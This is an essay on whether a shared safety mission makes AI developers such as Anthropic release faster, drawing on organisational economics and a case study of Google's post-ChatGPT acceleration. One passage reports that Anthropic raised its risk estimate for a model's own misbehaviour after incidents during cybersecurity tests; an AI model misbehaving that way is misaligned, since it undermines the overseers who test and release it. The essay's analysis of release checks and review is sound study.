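# Mission, commercial pressure and release speed at AI developers

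## The two questions and the background to them

AI developers are companies that train and sell advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the large ones state a purpose beyond profit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes itself as a safety company, and it has also been among the fastest to release new products. In February 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that Anthropic's safety mission is part of the reason for its speed. Bloomberg published the column as *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, and syndicated copies carry the headline *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*.

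### Olson's column

The argument depends on internal friction, meaning the time and effort lost to disputes, approvals and rivalry between teams. Olson sees a lot of it in the bureaucracies of Google and Microsoft and little at Anthropic, where staff agree about what the company is for. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees at the time and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. OpenAI employed about twice as many people, Microsoft 228,000 and Google's parent Alphabet 183,000, yet in Olson's judgment none of them had matched Anthropic's tools for writing code and operating computers.

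Boris Cherny, one of Anthropic's lead engineers, told Olson that anyone at the company would say they were there to make AI safe. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, cited military historians who hold that armies perform better when they believe in their cause. But Mallaby also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on belief in a mission. He said Anthropic concentrated on one very good coding tool, Claude Code, and won business customers with it, while OpenAI pursued several kinds of product at once.

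This is weak evidence for the friction claim. Most people at Google and Microsoft do not work on AI models, so the headcounts are not comparable. The launch count comes from Anthropic, and the column gives no matching count for Anthropic's rivals. Neither Cherny nor Mallaby describes a dispute that Anthropic avoided or a decision it reached sooner than another firm would have. The column makes a decent case that Anthropic ships a lot and that its staff believe in the mission, but it supports the link between the two with little more than the comparison with armies.

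Anthropic gives much the same account of itself. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values the idea that the mission lets staff "act swiftly together", where competing goals would pull them apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends a third to 40% of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). Twice a month he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document. One aim of this work on culture is to keep people from working against one another, which he said happens at other AI companies. Anthropic's praise of its own culture suggests that the management believes the theory, but adds little independent support for it.

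Olson ends the column with a doubt, expecting Anthropic to come under more pressure to put growth ahead of safety. The company was then raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. (A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by its latest share sale or the stock market.) The round closed that month at $380 billion, which includes $30 billion of new money, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. By November, after Anthropic's initial public offering, or first sale of shares to the general public, its market value was $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Olson returned to the same worry that month in a piece excerpted in The Week's *Anthropic*, citing Facebook after its 2012 offering as the precedent.

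### Cause and erosion

Olson's column joins an explanation to a forecast, and they need separate treatment:

- Does a strongly shared safety mission speed up releases, by removing the internal disputes that slow large firms?
- Do growth, rising valuations and rivalry weaken a developer's safety commitments over time?

The question about speed is causal. It asks whether the same company, with the same engineers, money and tools, would release less or later if its staff did not care about the mission. Mallaby's point about coding is one rival explanation. Another is AI itself: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A mission that the company has had since its founding is a poor explanation for a doubling within one year. (It might still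 explain why Anthropic was quick to begin with.)

Answering the question about erosion requires a record, over several years, of what developers promised and what they then did. The promises are safety commitments, meaning public undertakings to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Critics fear mission drift, in which a company's actual priorities gradually move away from its stated mission, usually without anyone openly deciding on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei acknowledged in the same podcast interview that Anthropic struggles to balance its mission against commercial pressure. Later that month, the company dropped a central pledge about when it would stop training. At the share listing in November, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, while critics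 quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expected the listing to test it.

The mission could be the source of Anthropic's speed and still weaken, so the answer to both questions could be yes. It could also weaken without ever having had much to do with the speed. If Olson is right on both counts, there is probably a feedback loop. Agreement on the mission lets the company launch sooner, the launches bring in customers and revenue, and investors then pay more for the shares. The company hires quickly and takes on owners who expect further growth, and all of this strains the agreement. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in late 2025, according to Dubach, and 5,300 a year later, according to The Week, so more than half of the people who are supposed to share the mission arrived within about twelve months.

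Growth can also support the mission, insofar as customers pay for safety. Olson notes that Anthropic's models ranked among the most honest on the market, which made business customers trust them more. The mission can contribute to growth in this way regardless of release speed, even if the friction claim is wrong.

### The developers and their stated missions

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which the software developer Simon Willison discussed in a blog post (Willison (2026)), has nearly the same sentence, but refers to "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead of long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company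 whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors have wide discretion over how much profit to give up. Few such companies trade on the stock market, and those that do are far smaller than Anthropic, as the Los Angeles Times points out. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

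OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation too, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% of the shares when the change took effect, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The mission statement no longer mentions safety, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune.

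Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models. Google formed it by merging two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* gives the company's aim as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity" and describes two internal review bodies, one that checks projects against Google's AI principles and one that looks at extreme risks from future systems. Such approvals could count as friction or as safety, depending on what they catch.

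In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg writes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, wants to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human ability, and Zuckerberg emphasizes each person having one to pursue their own goals. Meta began overhauling its AI work in the summer of 2025, and in October 2026 it released the models described in its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

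Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023 to build a "truth seeking" AI. His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In the merger announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), Musk gave the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". On its own page, *Understand the Universe*, the company more modestly promises AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems.

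All five statements promise something good for the public, so their wording can't explain why one company releases products faster than another. Olson's argument needs a shared mission, meaning a goal beyond profit that most staff know, believe in and use to make decisions. A statement on a web page doesn't show that staff share a mission, but her column includes better evidence from recruitment. When Meta tried to hire researchers away from Anthropic in 2025, Olson writes, its leaders assured them that Meta would move away from open-source AI, which anyone can use and alter freely and which Anthropic's staff considered dangerous. If recruiters with a very large budget thought they had to offer a change of safety policy as well as money, at least some of those researchers were probably sincere about their safety concerns.

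### How a model reaches users

Release speed means how soon and how often a developer makes new models or products available to users. Models and products need to be counted separately because a new model has to pass many more release checks (tests, reviews or approvals required before release) than a new feature on an old model. A new model's path through these checks is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of more than 200 pages on the tests behind the 1 September 2026 release.

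The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant and follow certain values. Engineers save snapshots of the model during training so testers can work on early versions. Checks can also begin at this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

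Developers next test what the model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's tests covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, the handling of harmful requests and the model's conduct when it acts on its own. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Such thresholds are part of a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. California and the European Union now have rules that call for such documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate one in May to show how it meets those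 rules.

When a model crosses a threshold, engineers have to add protections and test again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is an example. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a filter that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Tuning it takes work because a strict filter also blocks harmless users.

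Someone then has to approve the release, and test results alone do not settle that decision. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests, and went ahead with the release. Outside testers had a say in that decision. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model there moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each move, and the company accepts that its requirements slow releases.

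The first outside users are often a small group. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that supply critical software. Anthropic explained in June that it had held back general release until it had safeguards against misuse. That month it released Claude Fable 5, a version with those safeguards, to everyone. The less restricted version of the current model, Mythos 5.1, still goes only to vetted users. Governments can also delay a release. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary process for developers to share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI limited access to its new models before that process existed.

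Agreement among staff can save time at some of these steps. Teams that want the same thing can decide sooner what to build, who gets the computing power, which test results count as a problem and who signs off. Agreement saves much less time on running tests, waiting for outside testers, building a filter and watching how a limited group uses the model. A developer can shorten that part only with better tools, more staff or less testing. Agreement also doesn't shorten a 30-day wait for the government.

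A mission can save at most the time spent waiting on decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes ten weeks to go from its last snapshot to general release, with seven weeks of tests and fixes and three of waiting on decisions. Removing every dispute would cut the total to seven weeks, and going any faster would take less testing or better tools. Developers publish what their tests found but seldom how many days each step took, so outsiders can't fill in the real numbers. Amodei says Anthropic uses some of its gains to take more care. In the comparison quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it could drive at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. This is hard to check without those numbers.

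Approval is the hardest step to interpret. A quick approval can mean that everyone had already agreed on a demanding standard and the model met it, or that nobody wanted to press an objection, and outsiders can't tell which. The column's main figure, more than 30 launches in a month, covers products and features, most of which presumably ran on models that had already been through the tests. It is mainly relevant to the steps where agreement helps most, and is weak evidence about how soon Anthropic releases a new model.

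## How agreement on a goal saves time inside a firm

The idea that people who agree on a goal need less managing is much older than AI, and economists have worked out fairly precise versions of it. They mostly write about cost rather than speed, but much of that cost is time people spend negotiating, checking and approving, so the theory applies reasonably well to delays inside a firm.

### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

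The classic account is *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, by the management scholar William Ouchi (1980). Ouchi defines transaction costs as whatever people do to satisfy themselves that an exchange is fair, such as writing contracts, auditing, appraising staff and calling in outside experts. These costs rise when it is hard to tell what each person contributed, which Ouchi calls performance ambiguity, and when people want different things, which he calls goal incongruence. An organisation can tolerate a lot of either if it keeps the other low, and Ouchi uses this to distinguish three ways to run it.

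| Way of organising | How far goals differ | How hard it is to judge one person's contribution | What guides decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | A lot | Easy | Prices |
| Bureaucracy | Moderately | Moderately hard | Rules |
| Clan | Little | Very hard | Traditions |

Ouchi uses a steel mill to explain why bureaucracies exist. Its 10,000 workers could in principle be independent contractors who trade with one another, but they couldn't agree on prices because nobody can tell how much each worker added to a batch of steel. So the mill employs them and has supervisors judge their work. Supervision also fails when the work becomes so novel or intertwined that any standard a supervisor applies is arbitrary.

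The remaining option is the clan, a group whose members share the organisation's goals. Ouchi's example is the Japanese firm of the period, which hired inexperienced people, taught them to accept the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependants. Such a firm doesn't have to measure performance closely, because its employees are already inclined to do what is best for it.

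No firm can write a rule for every case, so staff refer exceptions to their managers. When the work is uncertain, there are many exceptions and managers become overloaded. Their decisions then get worse, as the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith pointed out, and staff presumably wait longer for them. In a clan, people who have absorbed the traditions share something close to a theory of how the place should work, so they can work out an answer without asking a manager. A new AI model raises many questions that no existing rule covers, so a developer could save a good deal of waiting if its staff shared such a theory.

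AI developers also resemble the firms in which Ouchi expected to find clans. They are technologically advanced, depend on teamwork, and change their methods often. It is very hard to tell what one engineer contributed to a large model.

The arrangement has weaknesses, though. Members of a clan judge each other through subtle signals that close colleagues can read but can't turn into explicit measures. The clan therefore has no audits to catch members who start to pursue their own interests, and Ouchi thinks any such tendency is destructive. Newcomers also need years to learn the traditions. Ouchi cites the industrial psychologist Elton Mayo, who regarded unstable employment as the main threat to this kind of control. On this account, a company like Anthropic, where more than half of the staff arrived within about a year, should find it hard to operate as a clan. Careful hiring could make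 up for some of this if recruits already share the goal.

Ouchi illustrates his theory with examples but does not measure how much any firm saved. He also treats pure clans as rare and expects real organisations to mix all three methods. A company with a strong mission will still have managers, rules and bonuses, so the useful question is how much management the mission can replace.

### Shared beliefs in a small model

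*Culture Clash* (2010), by the Harvard Business School economist Eric Van den Steen, makes the argument more exact. It treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values and derives what happens when people in a firm have more of them in common. Managers delegate more and monitor less. Staff coordinate faster, communicate more, put more effort into carrying out decisions, and spend less time on influence activities, such as lobbying the boss. These effects should reduce internal friction. In the same analysis, the drawbacks are that the firm experiments less and collects less information.

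A simplified model shows where the delegation result comes from. A manager and an employee face a choice between two courses, A and B. One of them is right and pays 1, and the other pays 0. The assumptions are:

- Each person has a favourite and believes with probability *p* that it is the right one, where *p* is more than one half.
- The employee has the same favourite as the manager with probability *h*, which measures how much the two agree.
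- They have seen the same evidence. If they disagree, neither takes the other's opinion as a reason to change their mind.
- The manager can take the decision personally, at a cost *c* in time and attention, or leave it to the employee.

A manager who decides personally expects *p* − *c*. A manager who delegates expects *p* if the employee agrees and 1 − *p* if not, which comes to *hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other, the manager will delegate whenever

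*c* > (1 − *h*)(2*p* − 1).

The right-hand side is the loss that the manager expects from letting someone else decide. It falls to zero as agreement becomes complete. Suppose everyone is 80% sure of their own view, so the manager expects to lose 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when the employee disagrees. If the employee agrees with the manager 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a manager who values the time needed to decide at 0.1 will step in. If the employee agrees 95% of the time, the expected loss is only 0.03, and the same manager will leave the decision alone. The right-hand side is also the most effort that the manager would put into monitoring the employee, so monitoring falls as agreement rises.

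This calculation does not include the actual chance that A is the right course. The manager trusts the employee because they think alike, and the firm saves the manager's time even if both are wrong.

The model also explains why people who agree gather less information. Suppose the manager can pay for a test that reveals the right course, and both people will accept the result. If both favour A, the manager already expects to succeed with probability 0.8, so the test is worth only 0.2. If the employee is in charge and favours B, the manager expects success with probability only 0.2, so the test is worth 0.8 because the manager expects it to prove the employee wrong. The manager will therefore pay for a test that costs 0.5 only if they disagree.

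Whether the test is worthwhile for the firm depends on how well founded people's confidence is. If people who feel 80% sure are right only 60% of the time, the test is worth 0.4 to a firm that would otherwise choose A. A pair that agrees will skip any test that costs between 0.2 and 0.4, even though it would be worth the money. A pair that disagrees may overpay, spending as much as 0.8. At an AI developer, the tests before a release are a way of gathering information, so the time saved on management and the time saved on gathering information may have the same source.

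A mission creates agreement about the company's ultimate purpose, but *h* measures agreement about which course to take. Two people who both want AI to be safe can still disagree about whether releasing a particular model this month would help. A mission raises *h* to the extent that people had been disagreeing because they wanted different things, and does much less where they interpret the evidence differently. Claims about the benefits of a mission often fail to distinguish between these two sources of disagreement.

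Firms tend to drift towards agreement anyway. In a companion paper from the same year, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen gives two reasons. People prefer colleagues who think as they do, because they expect those colleagues to make the right decisions, and people who work together learn from the same experiences.

Some of the resulting agreement may be only apparent. People cannot observe a colleague's beliefs directly, so they infer them from behaviour. Li and Van den Steen (2020) argue in *Birds of a Feather* that this inference, combined with the strong pull towards shared beliefs, produces social norms that people may enforce even when the norms conflict with their own views. This is one way a quick approval can conceal doubts.

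### Motivated workers and weaker bonuses

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Tim Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak reached a related result by studying pay. The paper deals with organisations such as schools, public agencies and charities, whose staff often care about the work for its own sake. In the model, an employee chooses an effort level *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and bears a cost of *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and gives the employee a bonus *b* and personal satisfaction θ, which is high if the employee believes in the employer's mission and zero if they care only about money.

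The employee's best choice is *e* = *b* + θ, so satisfaction and money both produce effort. The employer maximizes (π − *b*)*e* by setting the bonus at (π − θ)/2, as long as θ is below π and the job is already attractive enough for the employee to take it. Belief in the mission therefore lowers the bonus but still raises effort, to (π + θ)/2. If π is 0.8, an employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time, while one with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time.

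Weaker bonuses could reduce friction indirectly, since people have less reason to fight over credit for a launch. But the main effect in this model is that people work harder, which is a different way for a mission to increase speed. Olson's column on Anthropic conflates the two, with a headline about productivity and an argument about the absence of infighting. A company whose staff worked unusually hard might still ship a great deal even if they quarrelled as much as staff elsewhere.

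Besley and Ghatak also found that a close match between staff and mission can entrench resistance to change, because staff who joined for one mission lose some of their motivation if the employer changes it. In the example, the success rate would fall from 60% to 40% if the employer abandoned the mission, even if it doubled the bonus. Managers of a mission-driven company therefore have a commercial reason to keep to the mission, at least while the staff notice and care. But the company may also be slow to adopt a good idea that looks like a departure from the mission.

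### A review by five teams

As a made-up example, suppose five teams review a release one after another, and each review takes 2 days. If a team objects, settling the objection takes another 4 days. Suppose also that each team objects with probability 0.3 when the teams have different goals, and 0.05 when they share one.

With different goals, the reviews take 10 days and the company can expect 5 × 0.3 × 4 = 6 days of disputes, for a total of 16 days. When the mission provides a shared goal, the reviews still take 10 days, but the expected disputes fall to 5 × 0.05 × 4 = 1 day, for a total of 11 days.

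The shared goal also makes the timetable more predictable. The chance that no team objects rises from about 17% (0.7 to the fifth power) to about 77%. Predictability might matter as much as the average, because a company that knows when a release will clear review can schedule computing power, prepare customers and plan its next project.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Three variations seem particularly relevant to comparisons between AI developers:

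- **Fewer teams.** If only two teams have to approve the release, and they have different goals, the expected total is 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 days. That is well below the 11 days for five teams that agree. A small company may be quick just because fewer people have to say yes.
- **Reviews at the same time.** If the five teams work in parallel and settle any objections in parallel too, the expected total is about 5.3 days with different goals and 2.9 with a shared one. Changing the procedure saves more than the mission does (although some reviews really do have to wait for others).
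- **Disagreement about facts.** Suppose only a third of the objections come from different goals, and the rest come from different readings of the test results. Then a shared goal lowers the probability of an objection from 0.3 to 0.2, and the total from 16 days to 14.

In the original set-up, the saving grows in proportion to the number of teams. With 20 teams in sequence, a shared goal would save 20 days instead of 5. The theory therefore implies that a mission saves the most time in a large bureaucracy, which is also where it is hardest to establish. A small company with a strong mission has less friction to remove, so anyone who compares it with a very large company will tend to attribute part of the effect of size to the mission.

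The example also counts every objection only as lost time. Some objections point to real faults, and reviewers who think alike can miss the same fault.

### Evidence from ordinary firms

Studies of ordinary firms give the theory some support, although they mostly measure profit, survival or the number of managers. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) has by far the most data on what employees believe. It uses survey answers that companies submitted between 2006 and 2011 when competing for a place on Fortune's list of the best employers. The sample covers 456,666 employees at 429 listed companies, with 917 yearly observations. The paper measures purpose by averaging the answers to four questions, including whether the work is "not just a job" and whether employees feel proud to tell others where they work.

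Purpose on its own had no clear relation to financial performance. The study measured performance by return on assets (operating profit as a share of what the company owns) and Tobin's Q (the market value of the company's assets divided by their value in the accounts). In the analysis with the most controls, companies with more purpose had a slightly lower return on assets.

Gartenberg and colleagues then found two patterns in the answers that tended to accompany purpose. At some companies purpose went with camaraderie, where employees said that the place was fun or that "we are all in this together". At others it went with clarity, where employees said that management knew where the company was going and made its expectations clear. Only purpose with clarity was significantly linked to performance. Moving from the lowest tenth of companies to the highest on that score was associated with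 a return on assets about 3.8 percentage points higher, against an average of 10%.

That is a large difference, but it is fragile. It disappears when the authors control for the company's return on assets in the previous year, which they acknowledge may mean that success was producing the belief. Other results held up better:

- The link with Tobin's Q became weaker under the same kind of control but did not vanish.
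- Among the 29 companies that took part in all six years, return on assets was about one point higher when a company went from its own low scores for purpose and clarity to its own high ones. This survived the control for past profit.
- Shares in the companies that scored highest on purpose and clarity earned about 6.9% a year more than standard measures of risk would predict. Investors could not see the survey, so this was not a strategy that anyone could have followed.

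The link came entirely from the beliefs of middle managers and salaried professionals. The beliefs of senior executives, sales staff and hourly workers made no clear difference. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that the most valuable work people in the middle do, such as interpreting strategy and passing information up and down, is hard to write into a contract. This is very close to Ouchi's performance ambiguity. It also fits the delegation model, because middle managers who know what the company wants can decide more without asking.

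This result gives mixed support to the claim about Anthropic. The image of a company where everyone is in it together resembles camaraderie, which showed no benefit in this sample. A mission that helps an engineer or product manager decide what to do in an unfamiliar case is closer to clarity. Amodei's regular talks to staff from a written document look more like an attempt at clarity, so the finding is at least compatible with a benefit.

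The companies in the sample differed greatly from AI developers, however. They had an average of 15,000 employees and an average age of 59 years, and all of them had chosen to compete for an award as good employers. The study also did not measure how quickly they released products. A company can be more profitable without getting faster if it wastes less, keeps its customers or charges more.

Jesper Sørensen's *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002) bears on whether the benefits would carry over to a fast-changing industry. It compares ratings of the strength of large companies' cultures with how much their financial results fluctuated. The ratings came from an earlier survey by John Kotter and James Heskett, in which managers assessed other companies in their industry. Companies with strong cultures had steadier results in stable industries, but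 this advantage disappeared in volatile ones.

Sørensen's explanation is that a strong culture helps a company get better at what it already does, but makes it less likely to explore alternatives or notice that conditions have changed. This matches the reduced experimentation in *Culture Clash*. AI is one of the most volatile industries, so the finding is some evidence against culture alone giving a lasting advantage. It is only indirect evidence about speed, since a company can release products quickly and still have erratic profits. A company that improves one successful product very quickly might also be slow to see that customers want a different one.

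Of the firms studied, those most like a young AI developer are the nearly 200 Silicon Valley technology start-ups that the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed from the mid-1990s. James Baron and Michael Hannan, who summarised the project in *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (2002), asked founders how they had originally thought about employing people. Some wanted to hire stars and leave them alone, some wanted to attract engineers with interesting problems, and others relied on formal procedures or on direct orders from the boss. Under what the project called the commitment model, which closely resembles Ouchi's clan, founders chose people for their fit with the company, wanted them to feel that they belonged, and expected colleagues to keep each other in line.

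Start-ups founded on the commitment model were the least likely to fail and the most likely to go public. After that, their market value grew more slowly than that of companies built around stars. The model therefore seems to have helped most in the early years, and its benefits may not apply to a company that is already very large.

*Building the Iron Cage* (1999), a related paper from the project by Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton, comes closer to measuring internal friction. It examines how many managers and administrators the start-ups employed relative to their size. Companies whose founders had favoured bureaucracy later had more of them than otherwise similar companies with a commitment model. The founders' ideas therefore had a lasting effect on administration, as the theory predicts. But in companies with fewer administrators, other employees may have done the administrative work,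 so the finding doesn't establish that the total time spent on it was lower.

One study of start-ups from the same project did measure release speed, meaning how soon a company brought a product to market. In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (2000), Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri found that companies with venture capital reached the market sooner, especially those with an innovative product. They were studying finance and did not test for a shared mission. Still, any comparison of AI developers has to account for funding, because the developers that attract committed staff also attract a lot of money.

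### Success, belief and the content of a mission

Employees have good reasons to believe in a company that is doing well. Its products sell, its best people stay, and its management's predictions keep turning out right. Van den Steen's point about learning from shared experience also implies this, since people who have watched a strategy succeed will tend to agree that it works. A survey taken after the company has succeeded will show strong belief and strong performance together, even if the belief contributed nothing to the performance.

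Gartenberg and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that if success produced the belief, the link between the two would be strongest among executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most on results, but they find no link in those groups. This is decent evidence but doesn't settle the matter, because executives gave the highest scores for purpose of any group and their answers may have had less room to rise in good years. Gartenberg and colleagues describe their results as associations.

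A better test would need a change in agreement unrelated to performance. *Culture Clash* proposes mergers. When employees within each company agree with one another but the two companies think differently, a merger suddenly lowers agreement across the new company. The theory predicts that this leads to less delegation, more monitoring and slower coordination. Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is a candidate, but a test would need records of how long approvals took before and after, and would have to account for everything else that changed in AI over the same period.

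Even a convincing result about purpose in general might not apply to a safety mission. The survey questions about purpose concern pride and meaning, which don't give an employee a reason to hold a product back, whereas a safety mission does. A reviewer who shares that mission can serve it by objecting, so a company full of such reviewers might have more disputes than one where nobody cares about it. If each of the five teams in the example took safety seriously enough to object with probability 0.4, the release would take 18 days, compared with 16 for the teams with no common goal. A safety mission can speed up releases only if staff also believe that releasing soon is good for safety, or at least does it no harm, and people can be sincere about safety without believing that.

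## What slows large technology firms, and how they speed up

A shared mission can reduce delays caused by people wanting different things, but large firms are slow for other reasons too. They have more people to consult, an existing business and reputation to lose, and more exposure to lawyers and regulators. Google has had trouble with all of these. It has sped up a great deal since 2022 without adopting a new mission, which makes it a good case for telling the causes apart.

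### Four causes of delay

The simplest cause of delay is the number of people involved. The software engineer Frederick Brooks pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the number of possible conversations between two people grows much faster than the number of staff. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. A mission might shorten some of these conversations, but a team that changes a shared system still has to tell everyone who relies on it.

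Teams may also have conflicting goals. A research lab wants chips for its experiments while the cloud division wants to rent the same chips to customers, and someone senior has to choose. Olson's column is about this delay. A mission could remove it if both sides believed in the mission and it implied who should get the chips.

An existing business slows a firm even when everyone there agrees. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a search company could earn $40 million a year from a chatbot but would lose $30 million of search advertising to it. The net gain is $10 million, so the company won't pay $15 million a year to run the chatbot, although a newcomer would. Once a newcomer launches, the company loses the $30 million whether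 or not it releases its own chatbot, which is then worth running even if it earns only $20 million. The company changes course abruptly, without any change in its staff or their beliefs. Reputation has a similar effect, because a public blunder harms a famous company more than an unknown one. A mission would change this calculation only if the company were willing to lose money for it.

Legal and regulatory exposure is the cause that a mission affects least, and large companies attract more attention from regulators.

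### Google before and after the code red

Google was late to release a chatbot even though it already had the technology. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the company demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened Bard, which ran on LaMDA, to the public on 21 March 2023, 22 months after the demonstration.

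Google had commercial reasons to wait. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* noted that a chatbot could eat into Google's advertising business. Google was also under closer scrutiny than most companies, according to AI News (2023), which mentions the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020.

Google's reviews involved many people. According to Google, reviewers decide which of its AI Principles apply to a project, consult experts on privacy, security and fairness, compare the case with precedents, and then approve or reject it. If the project affects several products, a council of senior executives decides. Alex Hanna, a former employee, told Tech Brew (2022) that the approval process for publishing research was "really arduous". That comment is about papers rather than products, and it is hard to say how much of the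 delay to Bard came from reviews rather than from worries about advertising.

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai interrupted the work of many groups and moved teams to AI prototypes and products. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back for meetings on product strategy. Google planned more than 20 AI launches for 2023, and managers wanted generative AI added within months to every major service with over a billion users, according to The Decoder's summary of the reports.

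According to a company presentation that The New York Times described in January 2023, Google also opened a fast track for reviews, called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. The company planned to let development teams carry out some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Only weeks earlier, in *Responsible AI*, Google had called its more formal governance of AI key to its innovation strategy.

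These measures dealt with two of the four causes. Fewer people had to approve a launch, and the company accepted more risk to its reputation because waiting had become more harmful. Pichai could order both changes without persuading anyone to adopt a new purpose.

The emergency could itself be seen as a kind of shared mission, but its goal was to defend Google's business. One former Google researcher, quoted in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, described the change as a move from "peacetime" to "wartime". In terms of Van den Steen's model, a rival's success probably raised agreement about which course to take, without requiring a purpose beyond profit.

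An order from the top, like agreement among staff, speeds up approvals more than training and testing, so its effect at Google depended on what the company was releasing. Bard, a new product built on an existing model, came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Gemini, a new model, took until 6 December 2023, and Google held back the largest version until February 2024 for more safety testing.

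### Merging the two laboratories

Until Pichai merged them in April 2023, Jeff Dean led Google Brain in the United States and Hassabis ran DeepMind from London. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) describes duplicated work, competition for computing power, and a cultural divide between DeepMind's emphasis on research and Brain's on products. Pichai told staff that the combined unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", presenting the merger as good for both speed and safety.

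The merger addressed conflicting goals by changing who reported to whom. The first Gemini model followed less than eight months later, although nobody can know how quickly two separate laboratories would have produced one. The merger did not resolve a larger conflict between research and revenue. In August 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, The Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* cited earlier accounts by insiders that he had often put science ahead of making money for Google. His allies rejected this. Leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom they expected to be more interested in products. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini and the cloud business had "desperately" fought over computing power, and that the latter had won.

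More than three years after the merger, Google still had plenty of the friction that a shared mission might reduce. DeepMind's mission throughout was to build artificial general intelligence, but the rest of Google didn't organise its work around that mission.

### Gemini in 2025 and 2026

Google, which has more than 180,000 employees, nevertheless released models much more often. It put out three main versions of Gemini in 2024, eleven in 2025 and fourteen in the first eleven months of 2026, including models for images. The gaps between successive versions of Gemini Flash, a faster and cheaper line, shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20 over the summer of 2026.

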